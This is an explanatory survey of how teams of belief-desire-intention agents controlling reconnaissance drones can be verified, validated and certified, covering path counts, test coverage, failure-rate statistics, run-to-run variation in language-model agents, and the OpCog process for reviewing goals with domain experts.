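# Verifying, validating and certifying teams of cognitive agents in autonomous robots

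## Cognitive agents and the three questions asked of them

A cognitive agent is software that decides what to do by processing explicit beliefs, goals and plans, an approach modeled on human reasoning. Engineers have written such agents for unmanned aircraft, satellites and search-and-rescue robots. Several agents that act in the same environment and affect each other form a multi-agent system, usually with one agent per robot.

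Anyone who wants to deploy such a team faces three questions. Does the system meet its specification (verification)? Do the specification and the system meet the real need of the people who will use it (validation)? Will an authority, or a body it recognises, accept the evidence for a stated use (certification)? All three are harder to answer for agents than for conventional software. Fisher, Dennis and Webster (2013) write in *Verifying autonomous systems* that engineers care what ordinary programs do and when, but often also need to know why software that makes its own decisions acts as it does.

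### A team of reconnaissance drones

In *OpCog*, Reichel, Hochgeschwender and Voos (2008) describe a prototype team of unmanned aerial vehicles (UAVs, or drones) that they developed at the German electronics company ESG and the University of Applied Sciences Ravensburg-Weingarten, and ran in a simulator. The drones search an area for radar stations and surface-to-air missile units, as part of what air forces call suppression of enemy air defences. The mission succeeds when the team has located and classified all of them.

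No drone can do that alone, because each carries either a radar or an electro-optical sensor, in effect a camera. Both sensors can detect a target, but only the radar gives its exact position and only the camera shows its type.

The drones first exchange their mission goals and form a team if they can reach those goals only by cooperating. The team divides the area into sectors and assigns each sector to one drone, which searches it and reports what it detects. For the second pass, the team splits into subteams, each with at least one radar drone and one camera drone, and divides the detected targets among them. Each subteam computes a flight path that saves resources and avoids threats, merges its radar and camera data, and sends the result to the rest of the team and the operator on the ground, so that the result isn't lost if a drone is. A newly identified missile unit may force the subteam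 to replan its path. Throughout the mission, each drone must avoid other aircraft and the ground. If the enemy shoots one down, the others must regroup, and if the goal has become unreachable, they must recognise this and end the mission.

### One cycle of a BDI agent

Reichel and colleagues modelled the drones' decisions on the belief-desire-intention (BDI) scheme. The scheme originated in the philosopher Michael Bratman's work on practical reasoning, and the computer scientists Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff turned it into a logic for software. In this scheme, a belief is a stored record of what the agent treats as true, which can be wrong because sensors are imperfect. A desire is a state of the world that the agent is meant to bring about. An intention is a desire the agent has committed to, normally by selecting a plan.

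*Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (Agiollo and Omicini, 2025) describes the cycle function by function. A camera drone whose radar partner has just failed can illustrate the cycle.

1. The agent perceives. Its data link no longer delivers position reports from the partner.
2. A belief revision function combines the new input with the old beliefs and removes contradictions. "My partner is flying" goes out, and "my subteam has no radar" comes in.
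3. An option generation function works out which goals now arise, given the beliefs and the intentions already in force: find a new radar partner, go on photographing targets, fly home.
4. A filter function selects the goals that the agent will pursue, keeping to those that its beliefs show to be achievable. The drone commits to finding a new partner.
5. The agent chooses a plan for that goal, in most BDI systems from a library that developers wrote beforehand.
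6. It acts, and the cycle starts again.

A plan has three parts: the goal it serves, the beliefs that must hold before the agent may use it, and a sequence of actions and sub-goals. Fisher, Dennis and Webster give a toy example in which an agent has the goal of eating and believes that it has money and no food. Under the matching plan, the agent sets a new goal of going to the shop, buys food, sets a goal of going home, eats, and records the belief that it has eaten. A similar plan for the stranded camera drone would have it ask the radar drones without a partner to join, wait for an acceptance, and fly to the meeting point.

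If any step fails, the whole plan fails. The agent then looks for another plan for the same goal, taking into account that the world, and so its beliefs, may have changed. If no radar drone answers, a second plan might merge two subteams into one. The agent gives up the goal only when it has achieved it, when the goal no longer matters, or when it has no way left to achieve it. This failure handling is much of the reason for using BDI agents where things go wrong, but it also multiplies the courses of action a tester would have to consider.

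Descriptions of the scheme differ on whether an agent's desires must be consistent with one another. Reichel and colleagues require this, whereas Agiollo and Omicini require it only of intentions. The drones must both stay safe and survey the whole area, and these goals can conflict near a missile unit. In Agiollo and Omicini's account, such a conflict is normal and the filter resolves it, so a reviewer should examine the filter to find out which goal takes priority.

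Other architectures also build on models of human thought. Allen Newell presented Soar in *Unified Theories of Cognition* (1990), and the psychologists John Anderson and Christian Lebiere described ACT-R in *The Atomic Components of Thought* (1998). COGNET, short for "Cognition as a Network of Tasks", is meant for tactical military decisions. It keeps its picture of the world on a shared "blackboard" and runs whichever relevant task has the highest priority. Reichel and colleagues rejected Soar and ACT-R for their complex syntax, missing tools and weak support for teams. They kept BDI as the model but implemented it with COGNET's graphical toolkit, iGEN, because drone operators have trouble reading the formal languages that programmers usually use for BDI agents.

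### Where the choices come from

The German prototype is a fixed symbolic agent with handwritten goals and task rules. It gives a reviewer unusually good evidence, because an engineer can read its plans and trace a decision back to the beliefs and the plan behind it. Fisher, Dennis and Webster point out that such an agent usually reacts to discrete facts, such as whether fuel is below a threshold, and seldom to exact sensor values, so a program can search through its possible choices systematically. They contrast this with systems controlled by neural networks, whose reasons for acting are often opaque.

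Many newer agents learn some of what they do from data. Agiollo and Omicini classify these systems by which part of the BDI cycle uses learning, and this largely determines what evidence a developer can offer. Suppose a neural network in the camera drone labels a vehicle as a missile launcher. The plans are still readable, but the belief that triggers them is only as reliable as the network. The network's error rate on test images is weak evidence of that reliability if the mission area looks different from the images. If a learned component selects the plan, the choice itself becomes hard to interpret. An agent that keeps learning in flight poses another problem, because its software changes after it has been checked.

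In a third group, a large language model makes the agent's choices. Such an agent typically holds its picture of the world as text and derives its next steps from that text. Agiollo and Omicini treat the text as the agent's beliefs, even where its builders never use the word. Like the agent researcher Alessandro Ricci and his colleagues, they worry that builders are dropping beliefs, goals and intentions altogether because the model performs well without them. They think this may do little harm in a small system but removes the structure that sound engineering of a larger one depends on. Without that structure, verifiers cannot state and check a property such as "the agent never intends to enter a sector that it believes to be closed", because doing so requires intentions and beliefs to exist somewhere as distinct records.

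Hybrids try to keep that structure. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) describes NatBDI, in which people program a BDI agent in natural language, and ChatBDI, which joins a language model to the established BDI platform Jason. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025) proposes that, in designs of this type, the generative model may suggest beliefs and draft plans, while the surrounding architecture adopts, monitors and revises them under explicit rules. An adoption filter decides whether a suggestion becomes an intention, for instance by checking that it is feasible or requiring a person's approval. Execution monitors check whether the conditions for the plan still hold, and a reconsideration policy sets when the agent must reconsider its intentions. If a language model proposed that a drone approach a target through a narrow valley, the filter could reject the route for lack of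 fuel or hold it until the operator agreed. Engineers could examine the filter much as they would a fixed agent, but it stops only the bad suggestions that its rules cover. They would have little beyond samples of the model's behaviour for assessing the suggestions themselves.

### Verification and validation

Winikoff (2010), in *Assurance of Agent Systems*, draws the usual distinction between the first two questions. Verification compares the software with its specification, and validation compares the specification with what the user requires. The drone team's specification requires at least one radar drone and one camera drone in every subteam. To verify this, developers can simulate many regroupings and check that each subteam has both, or try to prove that every possible subteam will. To validate it, they have to ask domain experts and operators. A domain expert, who knows military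 procedure but not necessarily agent software, might object that one camera is too few to identify a small mobile launcher. An operator, who supervises the drones during the mission, might find the subteams impossible to follow. *An Overview of Verification and Validation Challenges for Inspection Robots* lists user validation, which means asking operators how they find the system, alongside physical testing, simulation and formal proof.

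A team can pass verification but fail validation. Suppose someone proves that the software satisfies the specification "the team will eventually locate and classify every target". Winikoff warns that "eventually" sets no deadline. A team that classifies the last launcher a day after it has driven away meets the specification but is useless to the air force. A fixed deadline would not solve the problem, because a reasonable time depends on the number and location of the targets. Winikoff suggests comparing the program with the best possible solution and requiring it to perform within a chosen factor of that solution.

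The same sentence also asks too much. If the enemy shoots down every radar drone, no software can locate the remaining targets, and so no proof of unconditional success can exist. What the user wants is success where success is possible, which Winikoff writes as

(I ∧ ∃A ∈ A\*. [A]G) ⇒ [P]G

Here I stands for the assumptions about the starting situation, G for the goal, P for the agent's program and A\* for the set of all action sequences open to the agent. [A]G means that G must hold once the agent has carried out A. The formula means that if the assumptions hold and some sequence of actions would reach the goal, the program must reach it. This is still slightly wrong. Suppose a target is in one of two valleys and the drone has fuel for only one. A successful sequence exists, but the drone cannot know which it is, and the formula would count a wrong guess as a defect. Winikoff thinks a formula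 that represents what the agent knows could fix this, but does not develop one.

The German project also ran into a validation problem. In a companion paper, *An Operational Driven Development Approach for Cognitive Agents in UAV Applications*, Reichel, Hochgeschwender and Voos report that the operator could easily reorder the goals so that accomplishing the mission always took priority over flight safety, and that this impressed the operator. But if a drone then took a fatal risk to photograph a target, it would be meeting its amended specification, and verification would find no fault.

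Proof has a different weakness, because it can rest on an unstated assumption. Winikoff shows this with a robot that collects rubbish on a grid, using a program of seven short rules. To argue that the program works, he defines a number, M = h/2 + Σw, where h is the rubbish the robot is carrying and w is the amount it believes to lie at each location. A location it knows nothing about counts as one unit more than the largest amount any location can hold. Sensing, picking up and dropping each lower M, and a move always leads to one of those three. So M must fall to zero, and at zero the grid is clean. In the implementation, however, the robot sometimes stopped with rubbish still on the grid, because it never went to dirty locations that it had wrongly believed from the start to be clean. The argument had assumed that the robot's beliefs match the world. A drone that wrongly records a sector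 as searched would fail in the same way, even though every step of its reasoning would look correct.

It is hard to establish how much harm each kind of error causes. Winikoff cites the sociologist Donald MacKenzie, who counted roughly 1,100 accidental deaths involving computers up to 1992. Faulty interaction between people and computers accounted for over 90 percent, and software faults for no more than 3 percent. The figures are old, and the 3 percent comes from two systems, a radiation-therapy machine and the Patriot missile battery, so the exact shares deserve little weight. Still, the figures suggest that a developer who only checks code against its specification misses the larger danger.

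### Certification and the origin of the question

*Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) defines certification as an independent body's determination that a system complies with regulations, meaning the rules, policies and lans set by an acknowledged authority. Standards, which panels of experts usually write, give guidance on how to prove compliance. Fisher and colleagues stress that the assessment is legal, not scientific. Verification and validation supply evidence for the decision but do not settle it. Given the same test results and proofs, an aviation authority could allow the drone team to fly over an empty military range but not over a town.

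Such a body may also need to know the agent's reasons. Fisher and colleagues compare a car that speeds because it has a false belief about the limit with one that speeds because it has judged this the best way to avoid a crash. Two drones that stray out of their sectors can differ in the same way. One may have a wrong position fix and need better navigation. The other may be following a plan that ranks escaping a missile above staying in its sector, in which case somebody has to judge whether the plan is right.

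Reichel and colleagues count the required safety, reliability and predictability among the main reasons why highly autonomous drones were not yet in operation. They add that industrial developers have to take certification into account, along with time, budget and staff. They close their companion account by calling for work on the validation and verification of cognitive agents, which they describe as "essential for certification". There they also refer readers to "Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems: A Perspective", a 2007 conference paper by Hochgeschwender and Voos. The project's own evidence came from simulated missions with different numbers of drones, sensors and amounts of fuel, which the team generally carried out as required.

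## Why testing cannot cover what the agents may do

A developer who wants to rely on simulated missions like those of the German project needs to know how many are enough. Winikoff and Cranefield (2014), in *On the Testability of BDI Agent Systems*, approached this question by counting the possible execution paths of a single BDI agent. For a program with 62 actions, they counted more than six trillion successful paths.

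### Counting paths through goals and plans

Winikoff and Cranefield treat a BDI program as a tree. Each goal branches into the plans that could achieve it, only one of which needs to work. Each plan branches into subgoals, all of which the agent must achieve, normally one after the other. A path records which actions the agent attempted in one complete execution, in what order, and which of them failed. Under a long-standing standard in software testing, a set of tests should exercise every path at least once, so a developer would need as many tests as there are paths.

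To get a formula, they assume a very regular tree. Every goal has j usable plans, every plan above the bottom level has k subgoals, and every branch passes through the same number of levels of goals, d. Suppose for now that the agent never retries after a failure. It can pick any of the j plans, and within a plan any way of achieving one subgoal can go with any way of achieving the next. The number of successful paths is therefore

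n(d) = j · n(d−1)^k, with n(1) = j

An agent with two plans per goal and two subgoals per plan has 2 paths for one level, 2 · 2² = 8 for two levels and 2 · 8² = 128 for three, few enough that a developer could run them all.

### What failure handling adds

The number of paths grows when the agent responds to a failed plan by trying another. For example, the camera drone that has lost its radar partner might have two plans of one action each. It can ask an unpaired radar drone to join, or it can merge with another subteam. Four paths end in success: asking works, merging works, asking fails and then merging works, or merging fails and then asking works. Two more end in failure, because both plans can fail, in either order. Without failure handling, only two paths would end in success.

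Now add a level. The upper goal has two plans, and each consists of two subgoals like the one above and nothing else.

- A plan succeeds if both subgoals succeed, which can happen in 4 · 4 = 16 ways.
- A plan fails if its first subgoal fails (2 ways), or if the first succeeds and the second fails (4 · 2 = 8 ways). That makes 10 ways.
- The upper goal succeeds if the agent's first choice of plan works (2 · 16 = 32 ways), or if that plan fails and the other one works (2 · 10 · 16 = 320 ways). That makes 352.

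Without failure handling the same tree has 8 successful paths. Almost the whole increase comes from the 320, where every way of failing combines with every way of succeeding afterwards. In general, if each plan can succeed in s ways and fail in f ways, a goal with j plans has

j·s + j(j−1)·f·s + … + j!·f^(j−1)·s

successful paths and j!·f^j failed ones.

Real plans do more than pass work to subgoals, so Winikoff and Cranefield also place an action before, between and after the subgoals. Each added action can fail, so a plan in the two-level tree can now fail in 31 ways instead of 10, and the upper goal has 1,024 successful and 1,922 failed paths. With a third level, there are 6,332,669,231,104 successful paths, compared with 128 without failure handling. The table gives their results for this tree and three larger ones. Its last column shows the maximum number of paths in a conventional procedural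 program with as many statements as the agent has actions.

| Plans per goal, subgoals per plan, levels | Goals | Actions | Successful paths, no failure handling | Successful paths, failure handling | Failed paths, failure handling | Procedural program, maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 3 | 21 | 62 | 128 | 6.33 × 10¹² | 1.82 × 10¹³ | 6.97 × 10⁹ |
| 3, 3, 3 | 91 | 363 | 1,594,323 | 1.02 × 10¹⁰⁷ | 2.56 × 10¹⁰⁷ | 5.39 × 10⁵⁷ |
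| 2, 3, 4 | 259 | 776 | 1.10 × 10¹² | 1.82 × 10¹⁵⁷ | 7.23 × 10¹⁵⁷ | 2.5 × 10¹²³ |
| 3, 4, 3 | 157 | 627 | 1.05 × 10¹⁰ | 3.13 × 10¹⁸⁴ | 7.82 × 10¹⁸⁴ | 5.23 × 10⁹⁹ |

The comparison favours the procedural program because hardly any program comes near the maximum number of paths for its size. Of the 8,448 possible loop-free programs with seven statements, only 32 have the maximum of 12 paths, and the average is about 4.4.

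Failure handling gives an agent more ways to fail but makes it fail far less often. Winikoff and Cranefield calculated the effect for three plans per goal, three subgoals per plan and a 5 percent chance that any single action fails. With three levels of goals, the top goal fails 72 percent of the time without failure handling and 0.81 percent with it. A tester would therefore have to run more than a hundred missions on average to see one failure, and an enormous number of different failures are possible. The 0.81 percent also assumes that actions fail independently and that there is always another plan to try. If there is a 5 percent chance at each attempt that no plan applies, the failure rate rises to 12.8 percent. Actions can also fail together, since a jammed data link could defeat every plan that needs a radio at the same moment.

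### How far the count applies to real programs

Winikoff and Cranefield call their assumptions unrealistic, and they made several checks. They first checked whether a real BDI platform behaves as their model predicts. They built two small trees in JACK, a commercial platform, and wrote a test harness that forced the program through every combination of choices and failures. JACK produced 6 paths for one tree and 162 for the other, exactly as predicted. This supports the model of execution, but not the assumption that real programs form regular trees.

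Winikoff and Cranefield analysed an application at the carmaker Daimler that used BDI agents to run business processes. Its published diagram shows 57 goals in an irregular tree, with alternative plans only at the lowest level. Without failure handling, the tree has 294,912 successful paths. With failure handling, it has about 9.7 × 10¹¹ if each plan contains one action and about 3 × 10²⁰ if each contains four. Winikoff and Cranefield regard these as underestimates because the real plans also contained decisions. Daimler's developers had tested ten scenarios and reported that it was difficult to find conditions for the plans that gave the right execution in all ten. The analysis covers only one application, and Winikoff and Cranefield had the diagram but not the running system.

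Many of these paths contain an unrealistic number of failures, so Winikoff and Cranefield counted only those on which at most a tenth of the actions fail. For the tree with three plans, three subgoals and three levels, about 8.7 × 10⁴⁷ successful paths remained.

The order of plans matters more than either of these points. The model lets the agent try its plans in any order, because different plans can become usable as its beliefs change. If a developer fixed the order and every plan stayed usable, the same reasoning would give the smallest tree in the table about 12.5 million successful paths instead of 6.3 trillion. A fast simulator could cover that many for a small agent, but the number still rises very steeply as the tree grows.

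Developers could also keep the trees shallow or switch off failure handling. Winikoff and Cranefield reject both as general remedies, because shallow trees make the agent less flexible and switching off failure handling removes its ability to recover.

### Branches instead of paths

Testing every path is a demanding standard that few software developers meet. Branch coverage, a weaker standard, requires the tests to take every branch at every decision at least once, in any combination. Aviation software standards also define coverage by decisions and conditions rather than whole paths. Winikoff (2017), in *BDI Agent Testability Revisited*, recalculated the earlier examples using branch coverage and found that the number of tests becomes manageable.

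| Plans per goal, subgoals per plan, levels | BDI agent | Procedural program without exception handlers, at most | Procedural program with 1% exception handlers, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 3 | 141 | 62 | 122 |
| 3, 3, 3 | 6,391 | 363 | 1,801 |
| 2, 3, 4 | 1,585 | 776 | 6,940 |
| 3, 4, 3 | 10,777 | 627 | 4,362 |

The last column makes the comparison fairer by including exception handlers, which take over when a statement fails and so resemble an agent's backup plans. With a realistic share of these handlers, a procedural program can need more tests than the agent in one of the four cases. Winikoff still concludes that agents are mostly harder to test, but the gap in the number of tests is much narrower than the gap in path counts. Switching off failure handling makes little difference to the number of tests. His first calculation, published as *How Testable are BDI Agents?* (2016),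 gave lower figures for the same trees, between 78 and 4,767. Branch coverage is feasible on either set of figures.

Tests that cover every branch can still miss most paths. Suppose a drone must find a radar partner and then photograph a target to identify it. The drone has two one-action plans for each subgoal, which give each subgoal 4 successful and 2 failed paths. The whole plan has 26 paths, because each of the 4 successful searches can lead to any of the 6 photography paths, and in 2 more the drone finds no partner. Eight tests can cover every branch, since six runs can exercise both the photography and the successful searches, and two more can cover the failed searches. The other 18 paths go untested. On one of them, the drone may use most of its fuel to reach and merge with a distant subteam, then choose a second low pass without enough fuel left for it. The tests would have included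 the merger and the low pass only in separate runs.

The main reason to want more than branch coverage for agents is that an earlier failed plan can change what a drone can safely do next, which depends on the fuel it has burned, the messages it has sent and the beliefs it has formed. Neither branch coverage nor path coverage covers numerical values, so a test suite could exercise every path without including the one wind speed at which a low pass fails.

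In practice, developers of agents that use a language model do not achieve even branch coverage. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (2026) examines the ordinary program code around such models and the decisions in it that depend on the model's output. Existing tests fully covered half of the decisions that enforce a policy (15 of 30), but only about 18 percent of those that depend on generated content and 21 percent of those that depend on feedback from the environment. According to *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026), no standard for adequate agent testing is widely accepted, and practitioners decide project by project when they have tested enough.

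### From one agent to a team

All these counts are for one agent pursuing one goal. In a team, the agents act at the same time, and the order in which their actions interleave can change the result. If two drones each carry out l steps, the steps can interleave in (2l)!/(l!·l!) ways. With ten steps each, a single pair of paths has 184,756 possible orders, and adding a third drone raises this to about 5.6 trillion. Many of these orders give the same result, for example when the drones photograph targets in separate sectors. Winikoff and Cranefield suggest looking for such equivalences, and they warn that the formula must be applied carefully when one agent has to wait for another.

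Message delays can cause failures when one agent waits for another's reply. Suppose a camera drone asks a radar drone to join it and allows thirty seconds for the reply. The radar drone accepts at once, but its message takes forty seconds to arrive. By then the camera drone has begun to merge with another subteam, and the radar drone is flying to a meeting point where no other drone will come. A reviewer who read only the drones' plans would not find an error in either one. A simulator that delivers all messages instantly would never produce this situation.

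The team may also lose members, and it matters both which drone is lost and when. A radar drone shot down before it has sent its position data leaves its partner with a different problem from one shot down just afterwards. If each of six drones can survive or drop out at any of twenty points in the mission, there are 21⁶, or about 86 million, patterns of loss, not counting the different things the survivors might do.

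Some behaviour arises only when agents act together. Winikoff and Cranefield give the example of ant colony optimisation, a method in which many simple simulated ants jointly find short routes. Testing one ant reveals little about whether the colony works. In the drone team, each subteam might correctly plan around a newly discovered missile unit, but all might choose the same safe corridor and crowd it. Testing drones one by one would miss this because the crowding is not part of any single plan. When it appears in a test of the whole team, the cause may be hard to find. *Before Autonomy Takes Control* (2026), a study of software testing in robotics, notes that when a failure is seen only at system level, it is often unclear whether a component, an interaction or the overall architecture caused it.

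Extra team members help less if they all run the same software. Sparrow, Tate and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems*, a report from the US Institute for Defense Analyses, warn that machines with the same design and training are likely to fail in the same way, possibly all at once. If three drones each had an independent 10 percent chance of mistaking a decoy for a launcher, all three would be wrong in 0.1 percent of cases, but three copies of one classifier looking at the same decoy could all be wrong in nearly 10 percent.

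### Deciding whether a run was right

A test requires running a mission and then deciding whether the drones behaved correctly. Testers decide this using what they call an oracle, which may be a list of expected outputs, a rule or a person watching a recording.

Testers cannot use the agent's own record of success and failure as the oracle that decides whether its behaviour is correct. Winikoff and Cranefield describe a traffic-control agent that achieves its goal by turning every light at a junction green, which is wrong even though its plan succeeded. Another agent fails to route cars across a blocked bridge, which is the correct result.

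For many situations, nobody has written down the right action. Suppose a drone is low on fuel with two unidentified targets ahead. It could photograph the nearer one, hand both to a colleague or fly home, and domain experts might defend any of the three. *Before Autonomy Takes Control* describes this as a particular difficulty of robotics, where several responses can solve the same problem and it is hard to separate correct behaviour from merely acceptable behaviour. In *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems*, written for an IEEE working group, Leahy, Asgari and colleagues (2024) say that people expect human decision-makers to act reasonably but find it very hard to turn "reasonable" into requirements. They say that even defining a correct decision is a challenge in circumstances the designers did not foresee.

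Testers can partly avoid the problem by checking general properties instead of exact answers. A program can check every simulated mission for two drones that came too close or a subteam without a camera. Such checks scale to millions of runs and catch serious errors, but they won't catch a team that keeps its drones safely apart and forms proper subteams but searches the sectors in a poor order.

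*VISOR* (2026) reports that judging a robot's behaviour beyond such properties is still largely manual work, and proposes using a vision-language model, which takes in images as well as text. The model uses a video of the robot to judge whether it did the task and how well, and estimates its own uncertainty. The trials covered four robotic tasks. Even if this works for a robot arm, a video of the drones would not show whether they were right to abandon a target, since that depends on what they believed at the time. The tester must also know the model's error rate. If it misses half of all failures, a series of tests with no reported failure provides half as much evidence that the robot is reliable.

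### What a clean record shows

Suppose the tester accepts that most paths will go untried and treats the missions as a sample. Let p be the chance that a mission fails, and let the missions be independent. The chance that n missions all succeed is (1−p)ⁿ. The largest p that still leaves a 5 percent chance of such a clean record satisfies

(1−p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1−p) ≈ −3. Since ln(1−p) is close to −p when p is small, p is about 3/n. After n missions without a failure, the tester can say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. With 300 such missions, the tester can claim a rate below 1 percent. To claim a rate below one in a million, the tester needs about three million missions without a failure, or about 4.7 million if one fails.

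Robotics experiments usually involve far fewer runs. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026), on generating robot control policies with language models, reports results from ten trials per task and notes that ten successes in ten trials are compatible with a true success rate as low as 72 percent. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulation benchmark, also uses ten trials per task and puts the uncertainty at about 30 percentage points either way for a robot that succeeds half the time. It recommends at least a hundred trials for conclusions about a single task. This many trials can be enough to compare two designs, but far too few to show that a dangerous failure is rare.

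Real missions cannot supply the missing test runs. Leahy and colleagues point out that collecting the data to check a requirement of less than one accident per million hours of driving would mean operating unverified vehicles for a long time. Sparrow and colleagues draw a parallel with explosives, which the US military accepts after analyses put the chance of catastrophe below one in a million or one in ten million. Testing could not establish rates that low, so the case for safety has to draw on other evidence.

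Simulation makes the number of missions less of an obstacle. If a mission takes an hour, a thousand simulators running in real time can complete three million missions in about four months, although strictly the count starts again whenever the developers change the software. The simulated missions must also be representative, meaning that situations turn up in them about as often as they will in service. This is the weak point, because nobody knows how often a drone team will meet each combination of weather, terrain, damage and radio interference. Sparrow and colleagues expect the relevant distributions to be unknown for autonomous systems even without an adversary. The drone team does face an adversary, and an air defence crew that discovers a situation the drones handle badly will try to create it.

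The error can be large. Suppose the simulator never delays a message, and the real team fails half the time when an acceptance arrives late. Three million simulated missions could pass without a failure. If late acceptances occur in one real mission in a thousand, the true failure rate is at least one in two thousand, which is 500 times the one-in-a-million limit the tests seemed to establish. More runs in the same simulator would lower that apparent limit without revealing these failures.

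Testers may do better to search for failures deliberately. Sparrow and colleagues consider efficient searches for problem areas one key to the problem, and Winikoff and Cranefield mention evolutionary testing, in which a program generates increasingly difficult test cases from earlier ones. Such a search can find the late message much sooner than random sampling if the simulator can delay messages. But its missions are deliberately unrepresentative, so the 3/n rule does not apply, and a search that finds no failures cannot be used to estimate the failure rate. Model checking avoids sampling by examining every reachable state of a program or model.

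### The same test, run twice

So far, we have assumed that an agent that passes a test once would pass it again. That is reasonable for a fixed symbolic agent in a simulator. In Winikoff and Cranefield's JACK experiment, the harness supplied a number that determined every choice and failure, so the same number always reproduced the same path. Agents that rely on learned models are often not repeatable in this way, because many such models draw random numbers as they generate an action. *Say the Mission, Execute the Swarm* (2026), which uses a language model to control a drone swarm, notes that identical inputs may lead to different control outputs and different swarm behaviour.

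In *GPT-6-Astra Lights Up Embodied Navigation*, Dai, Sun and colleagues (2026) had GPT-6 Astra steer a simulated navigator through unfamiliar buildings, using written directions and a single camera. It attempted each of 100 tasks six times, three times at each of two levels of reasoning effort. The average success rates at the two levels were 75.7 and 81.3 percent, higher than for any earlier system the team lists, though the conditions were partly different. Yet it succeeded in all six attempts on only 62 tasks, failed in all six on 8, and had mixed results on the other 30. Some of that variation may come from the change in reasoning effort rather than from chance.

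*AeroCopilotBench* (2026) gives a similar figure without that complication. It tests language-model agents on emergency procedures in a simulated aircraft cockpit, with twelve models attempting 73 tasks three times each. In 268 of the 876 pairings of model and task (30.6 percent), the model succeeded in some attempts and failed in others. Two models had nearly the same average success, 58.9 and 59.4 percent, but the first got 50.7 percent of tasks right all three times and the second only 42.5 percent. For ten of the twelve models, more than half the omissions of required steps involved a step the model carried out in another attempt at the same task. A tester who ran each procedure once could easily conclude that the model knew the step.

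Physical robots add further variation. In *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026), a low-cost robot arm ran the same trained model on the same ten object placements in two sessions, six days apart. It succeeded seven times in the first session and twice in the second. Ten trials per session is a small sample, and this control method was the least repeatable of those compared.

Simulators do not necessarily remove the problem. *How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments* (2026) describes an attempt to reproduce published results for robot models that turn images and instructions into movements. Even with the official models and random seeds (the numbers that start a random sequence), the scores on three tasks differed from the published ones by more than 27 percentage points. One suspected cause is small changes in lighting and shadow between simulator runs. *Understanding the Impact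 of Geometric Foundation Models on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports a smaller effect, with randomness in generating the actions changing average success by 2 to 3 points even with the same scenes and more runs.

Average success rates also hide differences in how an agent reaches its result. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) therefore measures the consistency of outcomes separately from the consistency of the sequence of actions, and notes that varying sequences change the ways an agent can fail and make compliance harder to audit. Agents can also repeat the same sequence with different inputs. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) compares repeated runs of software agents that call external tools. On a scale where 1 means identical, they scored 0.87 for choosing the same tools in the same order, but only 0.69 for giving those tools the same inputs. These agents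 did not control robots, but a drone could similarly issue "fly to" and then "photograph" in every run with different coordinates, and a path count would treat all of those runs as one.

The tester has to run each case many times, because an agent that handles a situation correctly only 70 percent of the time still has about a one in three chance of passing three tests in a row. Showing that an agent fails in a situation less than 1 percent of the time takes about 300 runs without a failure. Doing this for all 141 cases in the smallest branch-coverage suite would take more than 42,000 runs.

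High scores on short tests may also be a poor guide to performance on long missions. In *An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness*, Ramos Silva and Burke (2026) connected eleven language models to drones through a common interface and ran more than 1,000 simulated flights. Eight of the models completed between 90 and 100 percent of six flying missions. The researchers then had models supervise a longer mission, which a fixed script had flown for 37.8 minutes without trouble, and six of the nine scored trials failed. They trace the difficulty with multi-step missions largely to where the system kept track of progress. The starting point, the legs of the route and the test for completion existed only in the model's working text. The control software sent back status reports that appeared to cover the whole mission but were based on information about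 a single leg, and the models acted on them. The surrounding software therefore caused some of the failures, and the short missions had provided little opportunity to detect its faults.

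## Checking behaviour step by step with domain experts

Tests of a finished system come late and can miss a misunderstanding. If developers misunderstand what the air force means by a completed mission, they will build the mistake into the agents' plans and probably into the tests, so the drones will pass. Reichel and colleagues tried to catch such mistakes earlier with their OpCog process, in which people who know the mission help specify the drones' goals and review the specification before developers write the code.

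### What each party contributes

OpCog brings domain experts and operators together with the developers, who have to turn what both groups know into working software.

In the first phase, domain experts explain military procedures and the mission schedule. The developers advise them on the technology, and together they draw up a list of operational requirements, such as Team Building, Collision Avoidance and Team Reconfiguration. The domain experts can check the list themselves because it uses their own terms. For example, an expert might ask why the list doesn't require a drone to keep enough fuel for the flight home.

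In the second phase, the developers derive the agents' beliefs and goals from this list. They can load some beliefs before take-off, such as the boundaries of the area, but the drones must form others in flight, such as where a target is. The developers also work out which goals depend on which. These steps require interpretation, so the developers can make mistakes. For example, they might count a target as located after a single radar report when the domain expert expected two reports that agree. The goal would have the same name either way, so the expert can catch this mistake only by seeing how the developers defined the goal.

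In the third phase, operators explain how a mission runs in practice. The developers use this to work out the order in which the drones must achieve their goals, and an operator can check whether that order would work in the air. This phase produces a diagram of the goals, called the goal hierarchy, which the developers revise before they implement anything. Reichel and colleagues found the diagram very helpful for validation with the domain expert and the operator, because it is easy to understand and refine. The developers then code the agents and run them in the simulator, where an operator watches the missions.

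*Validating Human Behavioral Models for Combat Simulations* (Goerger) describes a US Defense Department guide that calls for validation at four points: designing the conceptual model, creating its knowledge base, implementing both, and integrating the result into a simulation. *An Approach to Human Behavior Modeling in an Air Force Simulation* (McNally, 2005) recommends that cognitive psychologists join domain experts and developers on the team, because psychologists are trained to draw out what experts know.

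OpCog leaves that difficult job to the developers. Batarseh (2011), in *Incremental Lifecycle Validation Of Knowledge-based Systems Through Commonkads*, points out that much expert knowledge is tacit and shows in what experts do. A pilot who is asked how to approach a missile site may give the textbook answer and then fly differently. Reichel and colleagues acknowledge as a drawback that developers who use OpCog still need a background in cognitive systems engineering.

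### The goal hierarchy

The hierarchy is a graph in which higher goals depend on lower ones. An AND link means the drones must achieve all the linked lower goals to achieve the higher one, while an OR link means one is enough.

Reichel and colleagues distinguish two types of goal by how the software determines that the drones have achieved them. The software can measure a "real" goal directly. For example, Team Building is a real goal because the drones either have built a team or have not. The software has to infer an "abstract" goal from the goals below it. No sensor measures Flight Safety, so the software infers it from Threat Avoidance and Collision Avoidance, which it can measure.

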